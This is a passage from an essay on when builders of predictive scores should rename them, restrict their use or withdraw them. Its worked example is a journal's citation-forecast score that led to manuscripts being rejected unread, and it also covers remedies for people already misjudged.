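A builder should rename a score whenever its name implies something the evidence doesn't support. "Five-year citation forecast" would fit at the top of the editor's page and would have taken no extra work. A footnote correcting a misleading heading is a poor substitute, because people see the heading every time they use the score.

Restrictions are appropriate when the evidence supports some uses but not others. Mukundan and colleagues warn that a limit recorded only in technical documents may have little effect, so it has to appear in the software and in staff procedures. The editor's software could hide the score until someone had read the abstract, offer no button for rejecting everything below a threshold, and refuse to calculate averages for individual authors. These restrictions would prevent people from misusing the score out of habit,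 though a determined buyer could get around them.

Withdrawal is necessary when the use buyers want depends on a claim that lacks adequate support or that new evidence contradicts. It is also the safer choice if mistakes would be serious and hard to detect or reverse. For example, the EU's AI Act has banned most AI that infers emotions at work and school since February 2025, and its preamble cites the scientific limitations of such systems.

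Removing a score from the screen does not help people who were already misjudged because of it. Mukundan and colleagues recommend that the institution reconsider similar past cases, correct its records, and tell anyone who received the faulty conclusion. The journal could offer a proper review to authors whose manuscripts it had rejected unread. That offer would come too late for the dosing paper, which another journal had already published.
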